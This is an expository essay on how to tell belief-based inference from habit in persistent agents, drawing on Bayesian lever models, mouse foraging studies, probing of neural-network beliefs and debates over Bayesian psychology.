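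However, the model may not have based its choice on the calculation it wrote out. It computed those numbers because it was instructed to, and the estimate it acted on may have favoured the familiar option. Patients' ratings raise the same difficulty, since a report can be accurate without influencing behaviour.

The smallest model in the study, Gemma2 2B, came closer to pure repetition. When its history contained many repeats of one action, it chose that action 96% of the time, however little reward it had produced. The 27B model did so 14% of the time. Training on rewards reduced the bias in the small model but did not remove it.

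As with the patients, it matters whether the repetition leads to worse results. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that three newer language models often stuck with an early choice between two equally good options, while people divided their choices evenly. The models still collected about 25 rewards in 100 trials, the average for any strategy.

### Whether a habit can be rational

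Some habits save more effort than they waste. Zhang and colleagues review earlier models, including agents that act on stored values by default and deliberate only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort.

With a payoff rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 0.01, the far-sighted agent presses the lever 141 times on average before it gives up. If it counts failures automatically but loses 0.01 of reward each time it works out whether the count justifies another press, deciding before every press would reduce its return of 6.86 by 1.41. Deciding only before every tenth press reduces the return by about 0.15, plus less than 0.1 for the few presses the agent makes after it should have stopped. The better policy is therefore to make nine presses in ten routinely.

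An agent may also follow a fixed rule, such as "quit after five failures in a row". For a lever with p = 0.9 and h = 0.01, five is the right number if each press carries a penalty of 0.1. Training could therefore produce an agent that counts failures to five and restarts the count after each reward. On this lever, the count contains as much information as the belief state, so an observer can't tell from the agent's presses whether it has a belief.

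The difference between the counting agent and the optimal agent appears when the lever changes. If the payoff rate falls to 0.1 and the cost to 0.02, the counting agent earns 0.53, while the optimal agent earns 6.86. An agent that could estimate the new odds would accept more failures before stopping. Recent outcomes determine when the counting agent stops, so it isn't repeating itself blindly, but it has no estimate to revise. In effect, the inference took place during training, and the agent only applies the result.

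Training doesn't always find such a good rule. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on choices between options with unknown payoffs. Their average losses fell, but they became more likely to abandon the best option for good and keep choosing worse ones. Within an episode, they chose the best option either nearly always or hardly ever.

Inference can also start a habit. The far-sighted agent has good reason to press through 53 failures on the unreliable lever, but each press also strengthens its habit. If each one moves habit strength 5% of the remaining distance to 1, the strength rises from 0 to 0.93. The agent may then conclude that the lever has broken but keep pressing out of habit. Its 54th press on the broken lever is unjustified, unlike the first 53, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Even the justified presses may have had two causes, if the habit had become strong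 enough to produce them without the belief that the lever might still work.

"Rational" and "habitual" are therefore answers to different questions. To call a press habitual is to make a claim about what caused it. To call it rational, in the sense of Bayes-optimal, is to compare the agent's policy with the alternatives. All four combinations are possible:

| | A current estimate drives the press | Habit drives the press |
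|---|---|---|
| No better policy is available | Pressing through 53 failures on the unreliable lever | Routine presses between decisions, when thinking is costly |
| A better policy is available | Pressing on because of a hazard estimate that is too low | Pressing on after concluding that the lever is broken |

The lower left case is still Bayes-optimal for the agent's own prior, but not for the world it is in.

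A habit can't be rational if the agent's own estimate favours stopping after every advantage and disadvantage is counted. For the agent built by Moskovitz and colleagues, the verdict depends on what the divergence penalty represents. If the penalty stands for a real benefit, such as faster learning on later tasks, the agent may be right to keep pressing for a while. If the designers used it only as a training device, the agent is giving up as much as 0.1 per trial without gaining anything in return.

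## Tests that tell inference from habit

An experimenter can tell whether inference or habit keeps an agent pressing a broken lever only under conditions where the two lead to different behaviour. The closest existing experiment to the lever is the foraging task of Vertechi and colleagues, in which a mouse pokes its nose into one of two ports for drops of water. Only one port is active at a time, and even that one doesn't give water on every poke. After any poke, the water may move to the other port without a signal, so the mouse has to decide from a series of empty pokes when to switch.

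### One reward is as informative as ten

As with the lever, one reward proves that the port is active, and further rewards add no information. A mouse that infers which port is active should therefore leave after the same number of failures since its last reward, whether it has had one reward on this visit or ten.

Vertechi and colleagues contrast this with a mouse that keeps a running value for the port, updated by the same rule as a habitual agent's stored value. Their full model tracks the difference in value between the two ports. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, the value starts at 0, and the mouse leaves once the value falls below 0.05. One reward raises the value to 0.2, and the mouse leaves after 7 failures. Ten rewards in a row raise it to 0.89, and the mouse leaves after 13 failures.

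The two models also predict different effects of failures that came before the last reward. These failures lower a running value, so a mouse that relies on one should give up sooner after the reward. If the mouse is inferring instead, the reward cancels the earlier failures, and they should not affect when it gives up.

### What the mice and people did

Vertechi and colleagues trained 18 mice for 12 days. The active port gave water with probability 0.9, and the water moved with probability 0.3 after each poke. During the first three days, the more rewards mice had collected on a visit, the more failures they accepted before leaving. By the last three days, the number of rewards no longer affected how many failures they accepted.

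A harder version of the test used only visits with exactly one reward. Each additional failure before the reward was associated with about 0.2 more failures after it. A running value predicts fewer failures after the reward, while strict inference predicts no change. The small increase may only mean that a mouse was more patient on some visits than on others.

The researchers then changed the odds. This table shows how many more or fewer failures 20 other mice and 20 people accepted, compared with the medium environment:

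| Environment | Chance of reward at the active site | Chance of a switch | Mice | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.61 | −1.39 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.3 | +1.77 | +1.48 |

The odds formula from the worked model gives the same order. A mouse that left once its port was five times as likely to be inactive as active would accept one failure in the easy environment, two in the medium one and four in the hard one. Mice accepted 0.42 more failures with the barrier between the ports, and people accepted 0.59 more when travel was slower.

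The comparison between the easy and hard environments is the most informative. In both, the drops were the same size and the mice averaged one reward per visit, but they accepted 3.4 more failures in the hard one. A running value with a fixed learning rate should produce a much smaller difference.

From the first session, people ignored the number of rewards, while mice took about six days to start doing so. The people were playing a video game in which they hunted an enemy hiding behind one of two edges of a castle wall. They may have learned from this story that the reward is always in one of two places, which the mice had to discover.

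Averages can hide differences between animals. Cazettes, Mazzucato and colleagues (2023), in *A reservoir of foraging decision variables in the mouse brain*, used a version of the task in which mice with their heads held still licked for water and ran on a treadmill to change sites. In 23 of 42 sessions, the number of rewards had little effect on when the mice left. In the other 19, the mice stayed through more failures when they had received more rewards. Four of the 21 mice changed strategy from one session to the next.

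### Silencing parts of the brain

Vertechi and colleagues also used light to silence one of two frontal brain regions during half of the visits. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex made mice accept 0.48 more failures on average, and silencing the orbitofrontal cortex made them accept 0.41 more. Someone who measured only average persistence would have concluded that the two regions do much the same thing.

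Without the anterior cingulate cortex, mice stayed longer by a similar factor in every environment and still ignored the number of rewards. Without the orbitofrontal cortex, they behaved like the untrained mice: they accepted 1.52 more failures in the hard environment but 0.19 fewer in the easy one, and about 0.36 more for each extra reward. Vertechi and colleagues conclude that the inference depends on the orbitofrontal cortex and that mice use a simpler strategy without it. The experiment used only six mice per region, but the same light had no effect in mice without the light-sensitive protein.

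### Timers and counters that reset

A mouse could produce the main result without a belief about the ports, by counting failures up to a limit and restarting the count at each reward. Vertechi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this alternative, a value learner with separate learning rates for rewards and failures. If the rate for rewards is 1, any reward restores the full value, so the value depends only on the number of failures since the last reward.

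Such a learner can match the far-sighted agent in the worked model. Suppose each reward sets the value to 1 and the agent stops once the value has fallen to 0.02. If each failure removes 7.2% of the value, the agent stops after 53 failures, the right number for the lever that rewards one press in ten. If each failure removes half, it stops after 6, the right number for the lever that rewards nine in ten. Vertechi and colleagues reply that adjusting the failure rate to the environment amounts to a similar computation. That is fair if the agent can work out the right rate for a new environment, but less convincing if it needs days of trial and error in each. The mice had four days in each environment during training.

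Mice also restart their timing after a reward that carries no information about later rewards. In *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* (Sutlief, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the chance of water at a port depended only on how long the mouse had been there, so the best policy was to leave a fixed time after arriving. Instead, well-trained mice mostly timed their departure from the latest drop. They waited less after drops that came late in the visit, and less when another port gave water faster.

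The recordings suggest how such a timer could work. After each drop, neurons in the dorsomedial striatum, a region involved in choosing and timing actions, switched one by one between high and low firing. The mouse left when about as many neurons had switched as on earlier visits. Another drop restarted the sequence.

An inborn timer of this kind can't fully explain the results of Vertechi and colleagues, though a learned counter might. Their mice began to ignore the number of rewards only after several days of training, and the number of failures was a much better predictor of when they left than the time they had spent at the port.

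### When the number of rewards should matter

Ignoring the number of rewards is a sign of inference only if one reward is enough to show that a port is active and the agent knows how the task works. A mouse on its first day doesn't know that the water moves between ports. Suppose it believes that each port has a fixed payoff rate, considers every rate equally likely, and leaves when its estimate falls below 0.3. It should then leave after 4 failures if it has had one reward, and after 25 if it has had ten. The untrained mice may therefore have been inferring from the wrong model of the task.

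The number of rewards should also affect when a forager leaves if some patches are richer than others. Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, tested 52 people on a visual search task and 18 gerbils at food spouts. Each patch started with a reward probability of 100%, 75% or 50%, which then fell steeply, and the forager had no cue to which kind of patch it was in. As with clumped prey, it made sense to stay longer after each find. People's decisions followed this rule, but the gerbils' did not, even though a forager that ignores the number of rewards in this task misses useful information.

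An experimenter can use this to distinguish inference from a resetting counter by changing how strongly a reward indicates that the lever is intact. Suppose a broken lever still gives a reward on 2% of presses, an intact one does so on 10%, and the hazard is 0.01. If the odds are 10 to 1 that the lever is broken, one reward lowers them only to about 2 to 1, and a second is needed to make "intact" the more likely state. An inferring agent that knows these figures should take the number of rewards into account on this lever but not on the original one. A simple counter resets fully after each reward on both levers, and a running value rises with each reward on both.

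### A battery for artificial agents

With artificial agents, an experimenter can control the whole learning history and replay the same episode as often as necessary. Suppose a meta-trained agent receives the payoff rate, the value of a reward and the cost of a press as inputs at the start of each episode. It has to infer only whether the lever has broken. The table sets out eight tests and what three possible causes of pressing predict for each:

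| Test | Inference | Slowly changing stored value | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an intact lever pay less often | More failures accepted | Fewer | No change after equally many presses |
| Lower the hazard in training | More | No change | No change after equally many presses |
| Give more rewards before the break | No change | More | More, if they took more presses |
| Raise the cost of a press | Fewer | Fewer | No change |
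| Show that the lever is broken | Stops at once | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing |
| Make the reward worth less | Fewer | No change at first | No change |
| Return the agent to its old surroundings | Resumes only if they are evidence of a working lever | Resumes if it stored a separate value there | Resumes if they trigger the press |
| Alter the belief inside the network | Stopping point moves as calculated | No change | No change |

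The two-state model gives numerical values for most of these predictions. The comparison below starts from a lever with p = 0.1, h = 0.01 and c = 0.02. The stored value has a learning rate of 0.1 and equals the lever's payoff rate when the failures begin, except in the row with five rewards. The agent with a stored value stops when that value falls to the cost of a press. The counter resets at each reward, and training has fixed its limit at the best number for the original lever.

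| Condition | Inferring agent | Stored value | Resetting counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lever | 53 | 16 | 53 |
| Payoff rate of 0.9 | 6 | 37 | 53 |
| Hazard of 0.001 in training | 100 | 16 | 100 |
| Five rewards in a row before the break | 53 | 30 | 53 |
| Cost of 0.05 | 38 | 7 | 53 |
| Reward worth 0.4 instead of 1 | 38 | 16 | 53 |
| Light shows the lever is broken | 0 | 16 | 53 |
| Light shows the lever is intact after 40 failures | 93 | 16 | 53 |

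No single row identifies the inferring agent, but the pattern across rows is much harder to imitate. The counter matches the inferring agent when the hazard changes, because retraining also changes the counter's limit. The stored value responds in the right direction when the cost changes.

The rows for cost and value also have to agree. The best stopping point depends only on the ratio of the cost to the value of a reward, so cutting the reward to 0.4 should have the same effect as raising the cost to 0.05. A network that stops after 38 failures in one case and 53 in the other is not calculating what a press is worth.

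The last row separates the effect of information from the effect of reward. After 40 failures, a light briefly shows that the lever is intact. The agent receives no reward, but its odds that the lever is broken return to zero, so it should accept another 53 failures. An agent that only counts failures since its last reward would accept 13 more.

An agent with a stored value would have stopped pressing long before the light came on. To find out how it responds to the light, the experimenter can feed the network a recorded history of 40 failed presses. Mikulik and colleagues did something similar in bandit tasks by giving the optimal agent the same record of actions and rewards that the trained network had produced. However, a history of 40 failed presses may never have appeared in the network's training, because its own policy would not have produced one.

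### How the tests can mislead

Changing the payoff rate or the hazard also changes how much the agent practises. Collecting ten rewards takes about 100 presses at a payoff rate of 0.1 and 11 at a rate of 0.9. If each press moves habit strength 5% of the remaining distance to 1, the strength reaches 0.99 on the unreliable lever and 0.43 on the reliable one. Repetition alone could then make the agent persist longer on the unreliable lever, as inference predicts. The hazard test has the same problem, because a lever with a hazard of 0.001 lasts ten times as long on average as one with a hazard of 0.01. The remedy is to compare agents matched on number of presses as well as agents matched on number of rewards.

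An inferring agent may also respond to the number of rewards if it doesn't know the payoff rate or the hazard. When the hazard is uncertain, a long period of steady rewards suggests that breaks are rare, which is a reason to accept more failures before stopping, whereas when the payoff rate is uncertain, several rewards in a row suggest that the lever is reliable, which is a reason to accept fewer.

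Raising the penalty for an action is simple with an artificial agent, but making a lever heavier for a rat also changes how the lever feels. If the familiar feel triggers the press, the change may weaken the habit. The rat will then press less and seem to have weighed the extra effort.

A light that reveals the lever's state means nothing to an agent that has never seen one. The network's response depends on weights that training never adjusted, so the agent may press on, stop or act erratically, and none of these would be evidence of inference or habit. The experimenter could include the light in some training episodes, but the network could then learn "no press when the light shows a fault" as one more habit. Another option is to train the agent with the light only at the start of episodes, then test it by switching the light on after a long run of failures. A correct response would be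 good evidence that the agent treats the light as information, but a wrong one would be harder to interpret because the network may have failed to generalise.

A network's reward forecasts can help distinguish inference from habit. Kuo and colleagues built agents with predictive components that forecast the next reward separately from choosing an action. If such an agent's forecast dropped to zero when the light showed a fault, the agent would have learned what the light means. Continuing to act despite a penalty would then be evidence of habit.

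A devaluation test can't distinguish inference from habit in a typical meta-trained agent if the experimenter merely decides, after training, that pellets are now worthless. The agent receives rewards as numbers, and training has already built their worth into its weights, so the decision changes nothing in its inputs. It will keep pressing the lever whether it tracks the lever's state perfectly or acts from habit.

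The battery avoids this by giving the agent the reward's value as an input, but a network could learn a separate response to each value used in training. The test should therefore use combinations of value, cost and payoff rate that did not appear in training. These should not all be close to the training combinations, because a network could find roughly the right stopping point by interpolating between those.

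An agent returned to its old surroundings may start pressing a lever again because of either inference or habit, so this test needs two groups of agents. The first group trains in rooms that each have their own lever. The second trains with the same lever in every room, and once that lever breaks, it stays broken. In the test, a lever works in room A and then fails 53 times in room B, and the agent then returns to A. An agent that uses inference should start pressing again if it is from the first group, but not if it is from the second. If both groups start pressing again, the sight of the room is probably triggering the action.

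### Reading out a belief

Researchers can also record the activity inside an agent's network while it works and fit a probe, a simple formula that uses this activity to estimate a quantity such as the probability that the lever is broken. An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information, as the untrained networks of Mikulik and colleagues showed.

Cazettes and colleagues found that neurons in the secondary motor cortex of mice, a region that helps to plan actions, carried information that the animals were not using. The researchers could read both the number of failures since the last reward and a running value from these neurons, regardless of which better predicted when the mouse left. How accurately the neurons represented a quantity in a session was unrelated to how well it predicted behaviour. The two quantities usually rise and fall together, but the researchers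 could still read each one after removing the part it shared with the other.

With a single lever, a probe can't distinguish the probability that the lever is intact from the expected reward of the next press. The two are proportional, and both depend only on the number of failures since the last reward, so a probe for any of these three quantities will also pick up the other two. Balcells and colleagues encountered the same limit in one family of their hidden Markov models, where beliefs and predictions of the next letter carried exactly the same information. They designed three other families in which the beliefs carried more information than the predictions.

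For levers, varying the payoff rate p is enough to tell inference from habit. With h = 0.01, the lever is about equally likely to be broken or intact after 2 failures at p = 0.9 and after 22 failures at p = 0.1. After 10 failures on each lever, the probability of a break is 17% on the unreliable lever and nearly 100% on the reliable one.

The experimenter should also fit a formula of the same kind directly to the history of presses and rewards. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used this control with language models that played games against opponents whose strategy they had to infer. When the opponent's strategy was fixed, the formula was nearly as accurate as the probe, because the answer was little more than the frequency of past moves. For harder questions, the formula did no better than chance while the probe still worked, so the model must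 have done part of the computation.

### Altering a belief

If a belief drives the pressing, changing the belief should change when the agent stops. Suppose a network has seen 10 failures on the original lever, and the experimenter replaces its belief with the one it would hold after 50. An agent that acts on the belief should stop after 3 more failures instead of 43. If the experimenter instead inserts the belief it would hold right after a reward, it should stop after 53 more failures.

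The experimenter should replace only the part of the memory that carries the belief. Replacing all of it would also transfer any counter, running value or record of past presses, so every kind of agent would change its behaviour. To tell a belief from a counter, the experimenter can swap the suspected belief between the two levers that are each about as likely to be broken as not. Almost nothing should change if the swapped part carries a belief, but if it carries a count, the agent will treat the reliable lever as if it had failed 22 times.

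A failed intervention doesn't prove that the network ignores its belief, because the probe may have found the wrong part of the activity. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) demonstrated this with a small transformer that predicted the output of a process with three hidden states. Ordinary regression recovered the exact Bayesian belief almost perfectly, but changing the network's activity along the directions the regression found barely affected the predictions. A regression with a penalty on large weights recovered the belief less accurately, but using it to change the belief mostly shifted the predictions as it should, with an error about a hundred times smaller than with ordinary regression.

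The weight that a regression gives to each independent direction of activity explains the difference:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance of the activity + penalty)

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe puts most of its weight on the second direction, even if the network doesn't use it. With a penalty of 0.01, the weights become 0.50 and 0.10. In the transformer, more than 90% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight lay on a single direction with almost no variance.

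Emneby and colleagues recommend trying several penalties and keeping the one whose probe is best at changing the output. For the lever, the experimenter should choose the penalty using some episodes and measure the probe's effect in others, because a probe chosen and tested on the same episodes might have worked only by luck.

Interventions on beliefs have succeeded in networks that make predictions. Balcells and colleagues also fitted their probes by regression without a penalty, and their interventions still shifted language models' predictions, so such probes don't always fail. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that transformers trained on the behaviour of interacting agents predicted almost as well from an inserted belief as from their own.

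The results are weaker for language models that choose actions. Sobotka and colleagues found that models were usually better at representing hidden facts about a game than at reporting them. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games, but changing those beliefs had a weak effect on their choices. The researchers selected their probes for accuracy rather than effect on behaviour, which may partly explain the weak effect. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the belief a model had not acted on moved its decision in the expected direction more often than chance.

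Damage to a network can also change what it does, so a change in behaviour alone is not enough to show inference. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), replacing the model's whole internal state over 12 tokens of reasoning changed its action in 25% of cases and produced the intended action in 21%. Skipping part of one layer, which targeted no particular action, changed the action in up to 29%. Pushing the state in a direction associated with an action worked no better than pushing it equally far in a random direction. An experiment on the lever should include the same comparison with a random direction and check whether the stopping point moves by the calculated amount.

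In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied mice that turned a wheel left or right while the better direction changed from time to time. The mice repeated their choices too often, though they responded faster when they did. Inhibiting the front part of the secondary motor cortex while the mice chose reduced this habitual repetition. When Cazettes and colleagues silenced the secondary motor cortex in their task, the failure count had less influence on when the mice left. The same region thus seems to contribute to both inference and habit, so its involvement in an action doesn't reveal which of the two the action reflects.

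### What would be strong evidence

Three results together would be strong evidence that an agent is using inference. First, it should stop after about 6 failures on the reliable lever and 53 on the unreliable one, in combinations of payoff, value and cost that it never met in training. Second, it should continue through another 53 failures when a light shows that the lever is intact. Third, changing its internal belief should move the stopping point by the calculated amount, while a random change of the same size should not. An agent that only counts failures could pass the first test if training had given it a suitable limit for every lever, but it would fail the second unless it had also learned to reset its count at the light. Even then, the swap between levers could still distinguish it from an agent that infers.

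The evidence for habit would be strong if an agent forecast no reward, had shown elsewhere that it understood the light, and still pressed when pressing made it worse off and it had nothing to gain by checking. If habit is the cause, changing the agent's belief should not affect its pressing, but removing the influence of its past presses should stop it. Many agents will probably give mixed results, because a belief and a habit can both contribute to the same press. The size of each intervention's effect then indicates how much the belief and the habit contribute.

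A single stopping point can't even separate beliefs from preferences. An agent with a hazard of 0.01 and a cost of 0.02 per press stops after 53 failures, and so does one with a hazard of 0.005 and a cost of 0.05. So does a third agent with a hazard of 0.01 and a cost of 0.05 that gets enjoyment worth 0.03 from each press. Changing the cost can help tell them apart. If the experimenter lowers it by 0.04, the third agent will keep pressing even when the light shows that the lever is broken, because its enjoyment of each press now exceeds the cost.

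No pattern of presses can distinguish an agent that enjoys pressing by 0.03 from one that finds each press 0.03 less unpleasant, because the net value of pressing is the same for both in every situation. Behaviour also can't show whether an agent calculates its response or looks it up. A large enough table, with an entry for every possible history of presses, rewards and lights, would pass every behavioural test in the battery without containing a belief about the lever.

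## The objection that some prior can excuse any persistence

A critic could accept the argument for persisting and still object that it is empty. Suppose an observer sees an agent press a broken lever N times and stop. The observer can call this Bayes-optimal if some hazard rate, payoff rate and penalty for pressing make N the best stopping point, and such values exist for almost any N. If the observer may choose them after counting the presses, calling the behavior Bayes-optimal only redescribes it.

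In the worked model, with a payoff rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 0.01, every stopping point is best for some range of costs. The agent should stop after one failure if a press costs between 0.098 and 0.099, and after 200 if it costs about a billionth of a reward. If the cost stays at the usual 0.02, stopping after 200 failures is still best when the hazard is one break in 180,000 presses. Some of these values are hard to believe, but an observer who wants to excuse the agent can always find values that make its persistence optimal.

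### One stopping point, many agents

For any hazard, the model gives the cost at which an agent is indifferent between stopping after N failures and pressing once more:

c = q / (1 − R + qT)

As before, q is the chance that the next press pays (here after N failures), R the chance of another reward before N failures in a row, and T the expected number of presses until one or the other. With a hazard of 0.01, this cost is 0.0187 for N = 53 and 0.0204 for N = 52, so 53 is the best stopping point for any cost in between. The same calculation for other hazards gives a whole family of agents that should stop after 53 failures on a lever that pays one press in ten:

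| Hazard the agent expects | Cost of a press | Its probability that the lever is broken when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0927 | 73% |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 0.02 | 0.0043 | 99% |

The agent in the top row expects levers to break rarely but finds pressing barely worthwhile, while the agent in the bottom row expects breaks twenty times as often but hardly minds pressing. An observer could not tell them apart by watching how each responds to a single broken lever.

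### The dispute over Bayesian psychology

Psychologists have debated this problem at length. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) argued that Bayesian models of the mind have far too few constraints, partly because modellers seldom measure the environment their models assume. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis argued that these models are unfalsifiable and gave examples, two of which correspond to adjusting the hazard and the cost.

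In one illusion, for example, objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. A Bayesian model explained this with a prior that most things move slowly, and this prior has more influence when the evidence is poor. The modellers had no independent evidence for the prior. Other researchers then found that people often overestimate high speeds at low contrast, and defenders of the model replied that a prior rising at high speeds would fit that too.

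The other example is penalty kicks. Goalkeepers save more shots if they wait to see where the ball goes, but they usually jump early. In one analysis, jumping early is optimal because keepers also want to avoid feeling they did nothing. Bowers and Davis find this explanation reasonable, but point out that if keepers had waited, the same analysts could have called them optimal at preventing goals.

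Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had confused models with frameworks. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and experiments can directly refute only the models, which make specific assumptions about specific tasks. They added that other kinds of model have just as many adjustable parts, which are less visible because nobody has to declare them. In their view, optimality is always relative to assumptions, and Bayesian models are usually meant to explain behaviour, not to show that people are optimal. Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, likewise denied that anyone held the extreme position Jones and Love had attacked.

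The distinction between models and frameworks applies to the lever. The claim that some prior makes this persistence optimal can't be false, but ailled-in model, in which the agent expects a hazard of 0.01, loses 0.02 per press and stops at the best point, can be. Bowers and Davis (2012) objected in a rejoinder that in practice researchers treat a model's success as evidence of optimality. Griffiths and colleagues accept that anyone who claims optimality needs strong constraints on the assumptions, and they cite a study that measured the real distributions of the quantities people had to predict and used those as the priors. Someone who defends an agent's persistence as optimal needs such constraints too, so finding a prior that fits the behavior is not enough.

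The definition of "rational" can be flexible too. In the model of Prat-Carrabin and colleagues, precise beliefs carry a penalty. If the penalty is very large and the person always makes the best guess given the resulting belief, they predict that the last outcome will repeat. Someone could follow this rule without any belief about how the world works, yet it counts as a special case of a rational model.

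### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

The critics of Bayesian psychology worry that beliefs and desires can be adjusted to fit behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem is worse if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. The paper describes an agent by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Its first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the rewards are.

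Each of the following agents would treat the lever in exactly the same way:

- It wants pellets and makes good inferences about the lever.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this pattern of presses regardless of its rewards.
- It gets a reward for each action it in fact takes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It dislikes pellets as much as the first agent likes them, and its planner always does the opposite of what would serve its wishes.

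More experiments won't distinguish these agents, because they behave identically in every situation. (Armstrong and Mindermann write as if the agent sees the state of the world, but the result extends to hidden states if the agent's whole history counts as the state.) Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The second and third agents require little more than a description of the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations, while a realistic account of someone's desires and biases is probably more complex. The fourth agent's description is the first's with two signs reversed, so the two are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language, so the argument about simplicity holds only for languages they would call reasonable.

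They conclude that the observer has to assume something about the agent's rewards or planner that observation alone can't establish. For the lever, it helps a lot to assume just that the agent prefers pellets to no pellets and isn't trying to fail. Hunger makes this assumption plausible for a rat. The training reward makes it plausible for an artificial agent, but not certain, because a trained agent often doesn't adopt its training reward as its goal (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

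### Holding one prior fixed across conditions

Once the observer assumes that the agent acts rationally on its beliefs, the agent's prior is much easier to pin down. With a meta-trained agent, the designer knows the hazard, payoff rate and cost used in training. If these are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.02, an agent that stops after 150 failures is not Bayes-optimal for its training, even though stopping then would be optimal under some other hazard. The test is less decisive for an agent that stops after 45 failures, because it misses the exact optimum but loses so little return that training may never have corrected the error.

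When nobody knows the agent's history, an experimenter can instead require one hazard and one cost to predict its behaviour in several conditions. The four agents that all stop after 53 failures on the original lever come apart when the conditions change:

| Hazard | Cost | Failures accepted if the reward doubles | Failures accepted if each press costs 0.03 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0927 | 88 | 0 |
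| 0.005 | 0.05 | 65 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 60 | 38 |
| 0.02 | 0.0043 | 59 | 31 |

Doubling the reward hardly separates the last two agents, but the extra charge does. Other changes distinguish the agents less. For example, if the lever rewarded nine presses in ten, the four agents would stop after 7, 6, 6 and 6 failures. Some results count against the objection because they fit no row of the table and no other combination of hazard and cost. For instance, an agent that accepted 53 failures in all three conditions would not be Bayes-optimal for a lever of this kind.

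Economists have a general test of this sort, based on Afriat's theorem. The theorem states exactly when a set of purchases at different prices is consistent with maximising some utility function that always favours having more. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears 2 on Monday, and the prices are reversed on Tuesday. A shopper with 4 to spend each day buys two pears on Monday and two apples on Tuesday. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost half as much, so the shopper would have to prefer each basket to the other, which no such utility function allows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the test to radars and other sensors.

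But if the shop sells only one good, every shopper who spends the whole budget passes the test. A single stopping point on a single lever is uninformative in the same way. Krishnamurthy also describes methods that infer a Bayesian agent's costs of continuing and stopping from its decisions in stopping problems.

### Reading beliefs from switching points

If the experimenter knows what an agent wants, they can infer what it believes from its choices. Levine illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments and is scored on curing the patient. A hidden variable determines which treatment works. The experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α, then varies α to find the value at which the agent switches treatments.

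Suppose treatment A can work only if the variable is 1, and treatment B only if it is 0. If the agent switches from B to A at α = 0.4, it is indifferent between them at that point, so 0.4 × (A's cure rate when the variable is 1) = 0.6 × (B's cure rate when the variable is 0). The agent therefore acts as if A's rate is 1.5 times B's.

A similar procedure could recover both of the agent's beliefs about the lever:

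1. Tell the agent the probability α that the lever is intact, and offer it one last press at a cost of 0.02. With nothing left to learn, it should accept if α × (payoff rate) exceeds 0.02. If it starts accepting at α = 0.2, it believes that the payoff rate is 0.1.
2. Show the agent that the lever is intact, let 20 steps pass, and again offer one last press, this time at various costs. If it refuses above 0.082, it believes that the lever has survived with probability 0.82, which implies a hazard of about 0.01.

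This works only if the experimenter knows the agent's rewards. If the agent valued a pellet at 2 instead of 1, switching at α = 0.2 would mean that it believed the payoff rate was 0.05.

Levine presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalises the two-treatment method. The theorem concerns an agent that faces many interventions, each of which changes how some variable in its environment behaves or hides some of its observations. If the agent's policy is nearly optimal under all of them, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its score. If the policy is exactly optimal, the model is exact, apart from rare coincidences such as ties.

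The theorem assumes that the experimenter knows the agent's utility and that the agent knows which intervention is in force. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environmental variables the score depends on. A silently broken lever therefore falls outside it. More importantly, the theorem applies to agents that do well everywhere, and an agent with a badly wrong hazard does not. The switching method can still reveal a mistaken belief, but only if the agent chooses well given its beliefs, which the experimenter has to assume. A later theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers goals that take several steps, but it also requires an agent that can achieve a wide range of them.

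### Fitting beliefs and rewards together

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, start from the assumption that an animal may have the wrong model of the world but acts optimally according to that model. They call such behaviour "rational but not optimal". Their method estimates the animal's model and its rewards at the same time:

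1. Train a neural network to act well in a whole family of tasks, with the parameters of the current task as one of its inputs. For levers, these would be the hazard, payoff rate and cost.
2. For a given set of parameters, calculate how likely an agent that believed in them would be to act as the animal did. The experimenter can't see what the animal saw, so this step averages over the observations it might have had.
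3. Adjust the parameters until the animal's actions are as likely as possible.

The method recovered the correct parameters of simulated agents in a neuroscience task called "catching fireflies". These agents were rational and belonged to the family that the method searched. An animal might not be rational or belong to that family, but the method would still return a best-fitting set of beliefs for it.

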